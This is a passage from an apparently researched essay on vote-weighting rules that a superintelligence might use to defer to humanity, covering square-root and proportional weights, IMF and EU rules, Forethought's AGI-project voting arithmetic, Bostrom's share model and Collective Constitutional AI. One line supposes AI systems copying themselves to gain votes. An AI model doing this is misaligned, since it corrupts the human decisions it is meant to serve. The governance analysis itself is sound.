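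The square-root rule depends on each state casting its votes as a bloc. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a union of one state with 80 million people and eight states with 10 million each, in which opinion everywhere is evenly balanced. With proportional weights, the large state has half of the votes and needs only one small state on its side. If each small state is equally likely to vote either way, the large state gets what it wants 255 times out of 256. With square-root weights, it needs three of the eight small states and still succeeds about 86 per cent of the time. If delegates could instead divide their votes to match opinion at home, the square-root correction would be unnecessary.

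A state's voting weight is also different from its power to affect decisions. In *Voting in the European Union* (2004), Życzkowski and Słomczyński describe the council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, even though it had a quarter of Germany's votes with about one two-hundredth of its population. Its vote would have mattered only if the other states had cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

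To make each state's voting power match its weight, the designers also have to choose the right threshold for passing a decision. For a council of *M* states with square-root weights, Życzkowski and Słomczyński recommend roughly ½ + 1 / √(π*M*) of the total weight. That gives about 61 per cent for 27 states and 54 per cent for 193.

### What if voters are not independent?

Penrose's derivation assumes that each person votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, and small departures from this assumption have large effects. If each of a million voters has a 51 per cent chance of voting yes instead of 50, the probability of an even split falls from 1 in 1,250 to practically zero.

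Not knowing which way voters will lean is different from knowing that they won't lean at all, so a defender of the rule can't justify it just by saying that nobody knows in advance which proposals will come up. If every level of public support from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely before a proposal appears, the probability that one voter decides the result in a state of *n* voters is exactly 1 / *n*. A voter in a state four times as large therefore has a quarter of the chance of deciding its result. On this assumption, equal influence requires power in the council to be proportional to population.

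Evidence from real elections fits the second assumption better. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues found that weights should rise with about the 0.9 power of the number of voters, so a state with four times as many voters would get about three and a half times the weight.

Kirsch and Langner reach a similar choice, but their goal is to keep the council's weighted vote as close as possible to the result of a referendum of the whole population, rather than to equalize influence. They call the gap between the council vote and the referendum the democracy deficit. If voters in different states are independent of one another, the best weight for a state is its expected margin, the average number of votes by which the winning side beats the losing side there. This makes sense because a delegate whose state has split 6 million to 4 million speaks for a net 2 million people.

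If all *n* voters are independent, the expected margin is about √(2*n* / π), which again makes the best weights proportional to the square root of population. But such margins are tiny. Among the 33.5 million people who voted in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, independent coin tosses would typically produce a margin of about 4,600. The real margin was about 1.27 million, and people remember the result as close. Voters in one country hear the same news and argue about the same events, so their votes tend to be correlated. Kirsch and Langner model this with a shared national bias that, on each proposal, makes everyone in a country more likely to vote one way. Expected margins, and therefore the best weights, are then proportional to population.

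If designers applied the formula separately to each country, a state whose broadcaster produces majorities of 90 to 10 would get eight times the weight of an equally populous state that usually splits 55 to 45, because its margin is eight times as large. It would be odd to give a state more weight because it has or allows less disagreement, so designers who use these models should assume that all states have the same pattern of bias and let the weights depend only on population.

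### Differences within and between countries

Many decisions involve choosing a point on a scale. A superintelligence might ask, for example, by how many tenths of a degree it should cool the planet. In *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018) study such decisions. Each voter has a preferred point, and each delegate adopts the preference of their country's median voter, who has as many compatriots on one side as on the other. The council then chooses the weighted median of the delegates' positions, which is the point that no alternative can beat in a weighted majority vote.

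Each voter in a country of *n* people has a 1 / *n* chance of being its median voter. For voters everywhere to have equal influence, each delegate's chance of deciding the outcome must therefore be proportional to their country's population. With many countries, that chance depends on the delegate's weight and on how likely they are to be near the middle of the scale.

If people's opinions everywhere are independent draws from the same distribution, the median opinion varies less in a large country than in a small one, just as a larger sample gives a steadier estimate. A delegate who represents the median of a country four times as large is therefore twice as likely to hold the middle position among the delegates. This gives the larger country twice the influence at equal weight, and doubling its weight raises that to four times, in proportion to its population, so square-root weights are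 fair.

But opinion may also differ between countries, for instance because people in one are generally keener on cooling the planet than people in another. Once these differences are large enough, a small country's median is about as likely as a large country's to fall near the middle. The larger country then gets no advantage from its position, and fair weights are proportional to population.

Square-root weights are fair when people differ within countries but little between them. As differences between countries grow, proportional weights become fair long before those differences account for most disagreement. In Kurz and colleagues' model, with opinions that follow a bell curve, the fair ratio of weights for countries of 40 million and 10 million people is as follows:

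| Variance between countries, relative to variance within them | Fair ratio of weights |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| One ten-millionth | 2.9 |
| One millionth | 3.8 |
| One ten-thousandth | 4.0 |

This is because the medians of such large populations hardly vary by chance, so even a slight national difference outweighs the chance variation. In the surveys described earlier, the differences between countries were often several per cent of the total, which is far above this level. Kurz and colleagues also ran simulations with the populations of the 27 countries then in the European Union, and found that the square-root rule very quickly stopped being the best as national differences grew.

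Kurz and colleagues still stop short of recommending proportional weights for Europe. People writing a lasting constitution might choose on principle to ignore national differences, even if they exist. A council could also use different weights for different subjects. Kurz and colleagues suggest that square-root weights might suit competition policy, on which countries may differ little, and that proportional weights might suit fisheries, where some members are islands and others have no coast. If a superintelligence used such a system, someone would have to decide which subject each question belonged to, and large and small states would have opposite interests in that decision.

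### A constant plus a share for population

The models so far assume that voters in different countries don't influence one another. But news about a superintelligence would reach nearly every country, and a frightening accident might turn people against it everywhere at once. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, add a global bias to the national ones. They find that the weights that keep the council closest to a referendum then have the form

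weight = *D* + *C* × (the state's share of the population)

where *D* and *C* are the same for every state. The constant *D* appears only if opinion in different countries is connected. If countries vote independently, it is zero and the weights are simply proportional. The American Electoral College uses a similar formula, with two electors for each state and one more for each of its seats in the House of Representatives.

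Connections across borders help small states because each state's vote is also evidence about the global mood. When Uruguay votes yes, it becomes more likely that people in other countries lean towards yes too. A small country provides this evidence about as well as a large one, as long as it has enough voters for chance to average out. The constant helps the council estimate a total that it hasn't counted, and isn't meant to protect small states from large ones. A superintelligence that could count the votes directly would not need the estimate.

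The constant can be large. In one version of the model, a state's total bias is the sum of a global part and a national part that vary over the same range. For *M* states, Kirsch and Toth's formula then gives weights proportional to the state's population share plus 1 / (*M* + 2). With 193 states, the formula divides almost exactly half of the total weight equally among the states and the other half by population. If the global part is much weaker than the national part, the constant shrinks towards zero.

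If the global part is much stronger, the best weights approach equality. This is weak support for the General Assembly's rule, because nearly all states then vote the same way and any other weights would give the same result. In some other versions, the best weight for a small state is negative, so its yes would count as a no. Kirsch and Toth point out that no state would accept this, and that such a state would have a reason to vote against its real opinion.

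The result also depends on how people influence each other. In *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021), Kirsch and Toth use a model of magnetism in which voters tend to align with one another directly instead of responding to a common bias. When this tendency is weak, the best weight is a constant plus a term proportional to the square root of population. When it is strong and all voters tend to align with each other, any weights will do. A designer can therefore get some idea of what matters from these models, but can't derive the weights without an assumption about future voters that nobody can check in advance.

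### Weighting by what people stand to gain

The criteria of equal influence and closeness to a referendum both treat every vote alike, even if one voter could lose their home and another hardly cares. In 2006, the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson proposed choosing the weights that give people the greatest total benefit on average. Under this welfare criterion, a state's weight should reflect how much its people as a whole can expect to gain when its delegate is on the winning side.

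Kurz and colleagues report that this criterion also leads to either square-root or proportional weights, depending on how opinion clusters. Suppose people form opinions in blocks of a million, so that a country of 10 million has ten blocks and a country of 40 million has forty. If each block is equally likely to go either way, the average margin is about 2.5 million in the smaller country and 5 million in the larger one, so the larger country should get twice the weight. Suppose instead that every country has ten blocks, perhaps because each has ten parties or regions, with 4 million people in each of the larger country's blocks. The larger country's average margin is then four times the smaller one's, so it should get four times the weight.

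The welfare criterion can also account for how much each population stands to gain or lose. If a plan would flood one country's coast and slightly improve the weather elsewhere, the people on the coast should count for more on that question. Fixed weights cannot do this, so the designers would need new weights for each question, and every government would have a reason to exaggerate its people's losses. A superintelligence might be able to estimate the losses itself, but if it used those estimates to set the weights, its own judgement would partly determine the choice it was supposed to defer to.

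### Five states under four rules

The table below shows the approximate share of the total weight that each of five states would have in a council of the UN's 193 members. In the last column, half the weight is split equally and half by population, as in Kirsch and Toth's example.

| State | People | Equal | Square root | Proportional | Constant plus proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.48 billion | 0.52% | 4.6% | 17.8% | 9.2% |
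| United States | 350 million | 0.52% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Kenya | 58 million | 0.52% | 0.92% | 0.70% | 0.61% |
| Norway | 5.6 million | 0.52% | 0.29% | 0.07% | 0.29% |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 0.52% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.26% |
| Smallest share of humanity whose states could form a majority | | 3.4% | 20% | 50% | 19% |

Square-root weights give countries of roughly 18 million to 100 million people, such as Kenya, a larger share of the vote than either equal or proportional weights would. Smaller countries would prefer equal votes, and larger ones proportional votes. Governments can work this out, so they are unlikely to choose a rule on its mathematical merits alone. When European leaders negotiated over voting weights in 2007, Poland, with about 38 million people, argued for the square root.

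The last row shows that square-root weights and constant-plus-proportional weights protect similarly well against rule by a small part of humanity, although they treat Tuvalu very differently. Proportional weights protect best against this, but they concentrate power in a few states. *Top 10 Most Populated Countries in the World 2026* puts about 57 per cent of humanity in ten countries. The seven largest, from India down to Brazil, would have a majority by themselves, so if governments cast the votes, seven cabinets could instruct a superintelligence without consulting anyone else.

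### Splitting a state in two

Under some rules, the people of a state can gain influence just by splitting it into two equal halves, even if nobody's opinions change.

- With equal votes, the two halves have twice the weight that the whole state had.
- With square-root weights, they have 2 × √(*n* / 2) = √2 × √*n*, which is 41 per cent more.
- With proportional weights, their total weight stays the same.
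- With a constant plus a proportional share, only the constant doubles. In the version in the table, India's halves would gain about 3 per cent, while Tuvalu's would gain almost 100 per cent.

A state that splits into more parts gains more weight. Yugoslavia had one seat in the General Assembly, and six UN members now occupy most of its former territory. At today's populations, their combined square-root weight is about 2.3 times that of a single state with the same total population.

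The increase is fair by Penrose's standard if the new states decide their votes independently. Slovenians no longer share a single vote with Serbia, and each new delegate represents a separate majority. But if one government controls both halves and they always vote together, the increase just rewards the split. With equal votes, a large state could create a dozen small ones that it controls and gain a dozen votes. It would also have less reason to merge with a neighbour, since the two would lose a vote.

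The designers could make successor states share the weight of the state they came from. That would remove the reward for splitting, but it would give people in new states less influence than people in older states of the same size. It would also preserve the original map arbitrarily, because Slovenia's weight would depend on whether it became independent before or after the superintelligence started counting states.

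Rules based on population create another opportunity to cheat. A government that overstates its population by 10 per cent gains 10 per cent more weight if weights are proportional to population, and about 5 per cent more if they follow the square root. It gains nothing if every state has one vote. No weighting rule discourages both invented people and invented states, so whoever runs the system would have to check for at least one of them.

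### How existing institutions weight states

*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a long shift away from unanimity. Early international bodies required unanimity because states would not let others bind them. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45 per cent of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. States are easier to persuade to join under a unanimity rule, but decisions are hard to reach. Majority voting makes decisions easier, but states that expect to be outvoted may not join.

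**The UN General Assembly** gives each state one vote and requires a majority for ordinary decisions. Important questions, such as admitting a new member, need two-thirds of the members voting. If every member votes, the 129 least populous states can reach that threshold with under 9 per cent of the world's people. Equal voting has survived partly because most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations. On questions of peace and security, binding decisions come from the Security Council, where five permanent members have a veto. States that tolerate equal voting in the Assembly might not accept it in a body that instructs a superintelligence.

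**The International Monetary Fund** (IMF), which lends to countries in economic difficulty, gives every member the same small number of basic votes, together about 5 per cent of the total. The rest depend on each member's quota, which also sets how much money it contributes. Governments negotiate the quotas, using as a guide a formula that they adopted in 2008:

quota = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

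GDP is a blend, weighted 60 per cent at market exchange rates and 40 per cent adjusted for price differences. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments and receipts, such as those from trade. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and gold. The exponent slightly reduces the advantage of large economies, so a country with ten times as much of everything gets a quota about 8.9 times as large.

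The International Monetary Fund gives every member state the same number of basic votes, plus further votes based on a quota that depends mostly on the size of its economy rather than its population. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and 4 per cent of the world's population. Changes to the quotas need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block them alone, which no other country can do. Developing countries complain that they have too little say over the conditions of the loans they receive. Weighting votes by economic size would be a poor way to find out what humanity wants, but it can persuade rich states to fund an institution. It may also be easier to defend where members are deciding how to use their own money, as they might be in a jointly funded AI project.

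The Council of the European Union uses a double majority for most of its laws. At least 55 per cent of the member states must agree, and they must contain at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. A proposal also passes if no more than three states fail to support it, so that three large states can't block everyone else.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński argue that the combination puts middle-sized states at a disadvantage, because the population requirement favours the largest states and the requirement for a number of states favours the smallest. Penrose had warned in 1952 that a double vote like this would tend to favour large countries.

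With the same percentages, a council of 193 states would need 107 of them to support a decision. The 87 smallest, with only about 2.4 per cent of the world's people, could therefore block one. India and China, with about 35 per cent, could do so if two middle-sized countries such as Kenya and Peru joined them. Under a double majority, a few large states or many small ones can thus easily prevent a decision but would find it hard to impose one. Like a veto for every government, this suits plans to alter the atmosphere better than measures against an engineered virus. Reversals also remain possible. If the states in favour have 65 per cent of the population and each is narrowly divided, fewer than a third of the world's people might support the decision.

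### What small states lose if every vote counts individually

If states serve only as registers, the designers don't have to choose between these rules. No majority can lose to a minority because of where its members live, splitting a state changes nothing, and the designers don't need a theory of how opinion varies within and between countries.

Voters in general even gain some influence. Suppose the world had *M* equally large states with *n* voters each. On Penrose's assumptions, a voter's chance of deciding a two-tier vote would be

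√(2 / (π*n*)) × √(2 / (π*M*)) = (2 / π) / √(*nM*)

In a single worldwide vote, each person's chance of casting the deciding vote would be √(2 / π) / √(*nM*). The two-tier chance is only about 80 per cent as large, so even when bloc voting treats everyone equally, it reduces everyone's influence by about a fifth. Both chances are minute, but blocs don't make each person's vote matter more, which removes one possible reason for using them.

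Small states would certainly lose influence as states in a worldwide electorate. Tuvalu has perhaps 6,000 adults, about one in a million of the world's adults, so campaigning for their votes would hardly be worth anyone's time. When each of 193 states has one vote, Tuvalu's government can trade support with other governments, ask for changes to a proposal, and join an alliance of island states whose votes larger countries need. Such alliances can put a subject on the agenda that a worldwide electorate might never notice.

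Whether this loss is unfair depends on why Tuvaluans should have had the extra influence. Each Tuvaluan would still count as much as an Indian or an American. Extra weight for small states also does nothing for coastal residents of large countries who face the same rising sea.

Extra weight is also an unreliable form of protection. Under the equal rule, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's on every subject, even those that hardly concern it, but 97 other states can still vote to flood it. A direct safeguard would work better. The superintelligence could refuse to carry out any plan that would make a community's home uninhabitable unless most of its residents agree, whether that community is a whole state or part of one. Someone would have to define the community and set the threshold for harm, and a few thousand people might block a plan that would save many more elsewhere. But the rule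 would at least give the veto to the people in danger.

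## Proposals for advanced AI that already use states

People who have drafted institutions for advanced AI have mostly started by asking which states have the power to build it or obstruct it, rather than which of these voting rules is fairest.

The most detailed proposal is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It describes an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and eventually superintelligence. Five of the nine proposed founding states, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies to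 do the development work, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside it.

In Forethought's plan, governments are clearly the principals. Each government would vote on behalf of its country, and the plan doesn't require it to consult its citizens first. Forethought published the plan as unfinished work that it doesn't intend to take further, but the plan is specific enough to show how the votes would work.

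### Who could pass or block a decision

Votes in the project follow equity, which the plan divides as follows. The population figures are rough.

| Holder | Share of equity | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 4% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | 5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 91%, if every other country qualifies |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | |

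A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. These countries share only 10 per cent of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. India would get about 0.9 per cent of all the equity, and Tuvalu about 0.03 per cent.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them even if every other state objected. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it), and which basic goals and rules developers should train it to follow (its alignment targets).

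A major decision requires two-thirds of the votes. The United States has 52 per cent, so it could block any major decision but would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass one. The nine founders together have 67 per cent, just enough to pass it. If the other eight founders split their 15 per cent equally, losing one of them would leave 65.1 per cent, and the rest would need votes from non-founders. Any four of those eight could also block a major decision, since only five founders would then agree to it.

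Countries outside the founding group, home to about 91 per cent of the world's people, could never stop the founders from choosing a superintelligence's goals. Even if they bought every share for sale, they would have 33 per cent of the votes, a third of a percentage point too few.

The plan's draft treaty leaves out the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. Under the treaty's wording, the United States could get the 14.7 points it needs from countries that had bought shares later, and so pass a major decision that all eight other founders opposed.

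Another gap concerns companies and private investors, who may buy equity but get no votes. Neither the plan nor the draft treaty specifies whether their equity still counts towards the total. If it does, the United States keeps 52 per cent. If it doesn't, and companies buy the whole 23 per cent, the American share becomes

52 / (100 − 23) = 67.5 per cent,

which meets the two-thirds requirement without any other country. Companies and individuals would have to hold at least 22 of the 23 percentage points for this to happen. But the project would sell the shares in stages, so if unsold shares carried no votes either, the United States would start with 67.5 per cent. Under the plan it would still need five other founders to agree, but under the draft treaty it would need nobody.

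It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes. The plan includes it in its distribution of votes, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership. If countries that hadn't joined could not vote their shares, the United States would have 58 per cent of the votes even if voting members held the whole 23 per cent. A treaty would have to settle these points before anyone could tell how much the other founders' consent mattered.

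The founders would also have some protection that does not depend on votes. If technically possible, the project would divide its encrypted model weights among them, so that two-thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock a model. Leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Canada would count as one founder in nine under these measures, although it might have only 2 per cent of the votes. The measures may matter more than the votes if the American government decides to ignore the rules and seize the project.

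### Why these nine states

The founding countries have about 770 million people, roughly 9 per cent of humanity. Forethought admits that this makes the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. The United States leads in AI and would probably refuse to join a project that gave it much less influence. If the United States built AGI alone, other countries would have even less say. A small group could also reach an agreement faster.

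Forethought makes other choices for similar reasons. It leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes the United States would refuse. It also leaves out Taiwan, which is at least as important to the chip supply as some of the founders, to make China more likely to join later. Taiwan could still buy shares as an ordinary member.

The plan therefore justifies choosing some states over others by what their governments have to bargain with, but doesn't address whether state borders enclose suitable groups of people. Acceptance also matters, but mainly by Washington. The argument for starting with existing states depended on almost everyone accepting them, and a project that leaves most states to share a tenth of the equity can't rely on such wide acceptance.

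A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), does discuss how to count people. If the first project to build AGI gains enough of an advantage to become a world government in practice, the note favours a system in which each country in the project has a fixed, weighted vote. It objects that one vote per country would give around 100 small countries at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Only about 60 UN members are that small, but the objection still holds. The note also objects that under one vote per person, a country could take over by multiplying its population, either with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children.

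Like the risk that AI systems would copy themselves to gain votes, this is a reason for a strict register, perhaps with a limit on how fast it can grow. It does not justify giving the United States a share of the votes more than twelve times its share of the world's population. The note also acknowledges that fixed weights could become very disproportionate as populations changed.

Its case for a coalition of democracies instead of a global democracy has three parts, one of which is again feasibility. Another is that widening the group adds little moral diversity, because going from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This may be a reasonable estimate of how many moral views the project would take into account, but it is a poor measure of fairness. By the same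 arithmetic, taking the vote away from every woman in a country would count as a small change, because it would only halve the electorate.

The remaining argument is that a global electorate might favour authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. The difference is large enough to worry about, but support for a strong leader at home does not imply support for a foreign one. A fixed list of democracies is also risky, since the largest founder lost its classification as a liberal democracy in 2025.

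Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary, partly because people could design a better one with AGI's help. The draft treaty promises a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but doesn't specify what happens if the members fail to reach one. Amendments count as major decisions, so if the old rules continued, the United States could keep them by refusing every replacement.

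### Intelsat and the value of a way out

The plan takes its structure from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat allocated votes. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, so calls between Hawaii and the mainland helped the United States start with about 60 per cent of the votes. The agreement guaranteed that the US share would never fall below 50.5 per cent.

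Important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so some Europeans had to agree. But for matters such as the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Europe could therefore delay a launch but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

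The United States had kept the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and created an assembly with one vote per country, but other bodies still weighted votes by use or investment.

Intelsat is evidence that states can start with a lopsided arrangement and make it more equal within a decade. But the United States agreed to renegotiate when everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought points out that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence over AGI if its dominance were growing.

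Countries that disliked Intelsat also had alternatives. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small, and other countries later built national and regional networks. The AGI project would try to prevent such alternatives by having its members give up training rival models and by excluding countries that refused to stop from trade in AI. If the project succeeded, a dissatisfied state would have no other superintelligence to turn to.

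Weighting votes by traffic also made more sense for a telephone system than weighting them by use would for AGI. Heavy users of a telephone system have more at stake in how it runs, and they paid for more of it. But a Bangladeshi farmer who never uses an AI system may still have to live under rules that it enforces.

### Buying a say

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes distributing votes through the sale of shares instead of assigning them to states. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to governments, investment funds and private individuals around the world. In the version with a single American company, the US government would regulate the company but promise not to seize it. Foreigners would have a stake in its success, so they would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

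States would still affect who had influence. Bostrom suggests that a single foreign country, counting its government and citizens together, might own up to some high limit, such as 20 per cent of the company. The limit would be the same for India as for Norway, which has far fewer people but a larger state investment fund. The company could also sell shares with one vote each to anyone, and shares with 10 or 1,000 votes only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. Bostrom takes borders as given, but the proposal doesn't fit any of the three ways of using states, because the company would count shares instead of people or countries.

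Bostrom acknowledges that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, but again argues that the alternatives are worse. A project run by the American government alone would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world. It would be 0.96 for a project that all Americans controlled equally and nobody else controlled.

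The same measure can be applied to the votes in the Forethought plan. If other countries bought all the shares for sale in proportion to their populations, and each government's votes belonged equally to its citizens, the coefficient would be about 0.6, much more equal than for share ownership. But this calculation counts 52 per cent of the votes as about half of the control. Since 52 per cent is enough to decide ordinary matters alone, the coefficient for control over those decisions returns to 0.96.

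Share classes create a similar problem for Bostrom's estimate. If one share in a hundred carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the owners of that one per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration. He would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but he also suggests that the most powerful shares could go to "key parties" as founder shares. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objects that the idea seems to legitimise extra influence for the founders and early investors of AI companies.

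Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them and let them decide democratically how to vote. A Kenyan public fund could do this, for example. But Kenya could then buy only as much influence as its budget allowed, so influence over the superintelligence would depend more on money than on population.

### Where governments discuss AI now

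Countries that would have almost no power in these projects already have a seat at the UN, but they can decide very little there about AI. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. Both are limited to non-military uses of AI.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years. The UN Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two of the same nationality to ensure a mixture of experts. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a Nigerian member does not speak for Nigeria. They write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it.

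The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour when the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members recorded no vote. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two nominations from the United States, so the country has two experts on a panel its government voted against. Under the voting rules of Forethought's project, the votes of the United States and Paraguay would have been enough to defeat the other 117.

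The Dialogue is open to governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations attended the first meeting, held over two days in Geneva in July 2026. Its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary. Participants broadly agreed that countries have unequal access to computing power and skills, and that children need protection from harms caused by AI.

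Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the forum's legitimacy comes from including all countries on formally equal terms, which also makes it hard for them to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the same organisation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those would feed into a wider UN review of digital policy in September 2027 but would not bind any government or company.

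The Dialogue also treats governments as principals and uses UN membership to decide whom to invite. The organisers did not need to defend this choice, because delegates who can only talk have little reason to fight over who gets a seat. If the Dialogue could instruct a superintelligence, governments would probably care much more about who was invited and how votes were counted. Their acceptance of it as a forum is therefore weak evidence that they would accept the same membership in a body with real power.

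Smaller groups of governments also meet about AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the 2026 G7 summit in France, where leaders of some of the richest democracies met executives of leading AI companies. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Kenya would be represented through the African Union, but Pakistan, with about 250 million people, has no seat. G20 members work by consensus and their declarations are not legally binding, so a compact would depend on governments choosing to follow it.

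### Asking one country's public

AI companies have sometimes asked the public directly how their models should behave, often within one country. The best-known early example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the country's population in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a model to follow it.

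About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with ideas in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. In tests, the model trained on the public version showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics. The experiment showed that a company could use public input to train a working model, at least on a small scale.

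The researchers' software, Polis, sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying together the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. A statement with support in both groups could therefore outscore one that more people agreed with overall. Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200. A statement supported by everyone in the large group but only half of the small group has 90 per cent support overall and scores 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. A statement supported by 90 per cent of the large group and 80 per cent of the small one has only 88 per cent support overall but scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

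This protects a minority much as counting by state sometimes does, but it groups people by opinion instead of address. It could protect a linguistic minority spread across a country, or people on both sides of a border who share a view, if their votes differ enough from everyone else's for the software to detect them. But the groups depend on which statements people vote on, so whoever selects the statements can affect who counts as a minority.

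The sample was still drawn only from the United States. The researchers took care to make it resemble American adults, but that does not explain why Americans should write rules for a chatbot that people elsewhere also use. A national sample was convenient because a single country has a census to match and, in this case, a common language. That seems a good enough reason for a small experiment, but it would be a poor one for leaving Kenyans and Peruvians out of the instructions to a superintelligence.

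Later exercises have included more countries. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants deliberated with people from their own country, and the organisers could compare the four publics without combining their views into one decision. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge chatbot responses, compared their preferences with its written rules for its models, and changed some of the rules as a result.

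These exercises come closest to using states as registers, because they count individuals and use national populations mainly to decide whom to recruit. They also leave the final decision with the company. OpenAI chose which suggested changes to adopt, and Anthropic did not commit to using the public's constitution in its products. Someone who wanted a superintelligence to defer to such a panel would have to make its answers binding, and would then need a much better reason for choosing the countries its members come from.

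## Stateless people, refugees and others without a usable citizenship

A superintelligence that started with existing states and the citizens they recognise would leave out people whom no state recognises, and it might hear from refugees only through the governments they fled. Even a panel with members from every country would miss people whom no country lists.

### How people drop out of a count by citizenship

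The figures below come from *Global Trends* (June 2026) by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR; *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025) by UN DESA; and *Global progress in identification* by the World Bank.

| Group | Latest figure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless people | 4.5 million reported | No state lists them |
| Refugees | 41.6 million | The state that lists them may be the one they fled |
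| Asylum-seekers | 9 million | The same, and no other state has accepted them yet |
| Internally displaced people | 68.7 million | Their own state may be unable or unwilling to reach them |
| International migrants | 304 million | Many have no say where they live |
| People without official proof of identity | More than 800 million | They cannot show which list they belong on |

Most refugees have a nationality, but it may do little for them. An Afghan journalist who fled the Taliban is still an Afghan citizen, so under a rule that counts citizens, the Taliban would keep the list of citizens and collect the journalist's vote. If governments were the principals, the Taliban would speak for everyone who had fled them. Other refugees still have a government that wants to represent them. Ukrainians who fled the Russian invasion could probably vote through a Ukrainian embassy.

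Internally displaced people are still in their own country and usually keep their citizenship. But they may be far from the district where they registered to vote, or in an area their government does not control. Sudan alone has 9.1 million internally displaced people.

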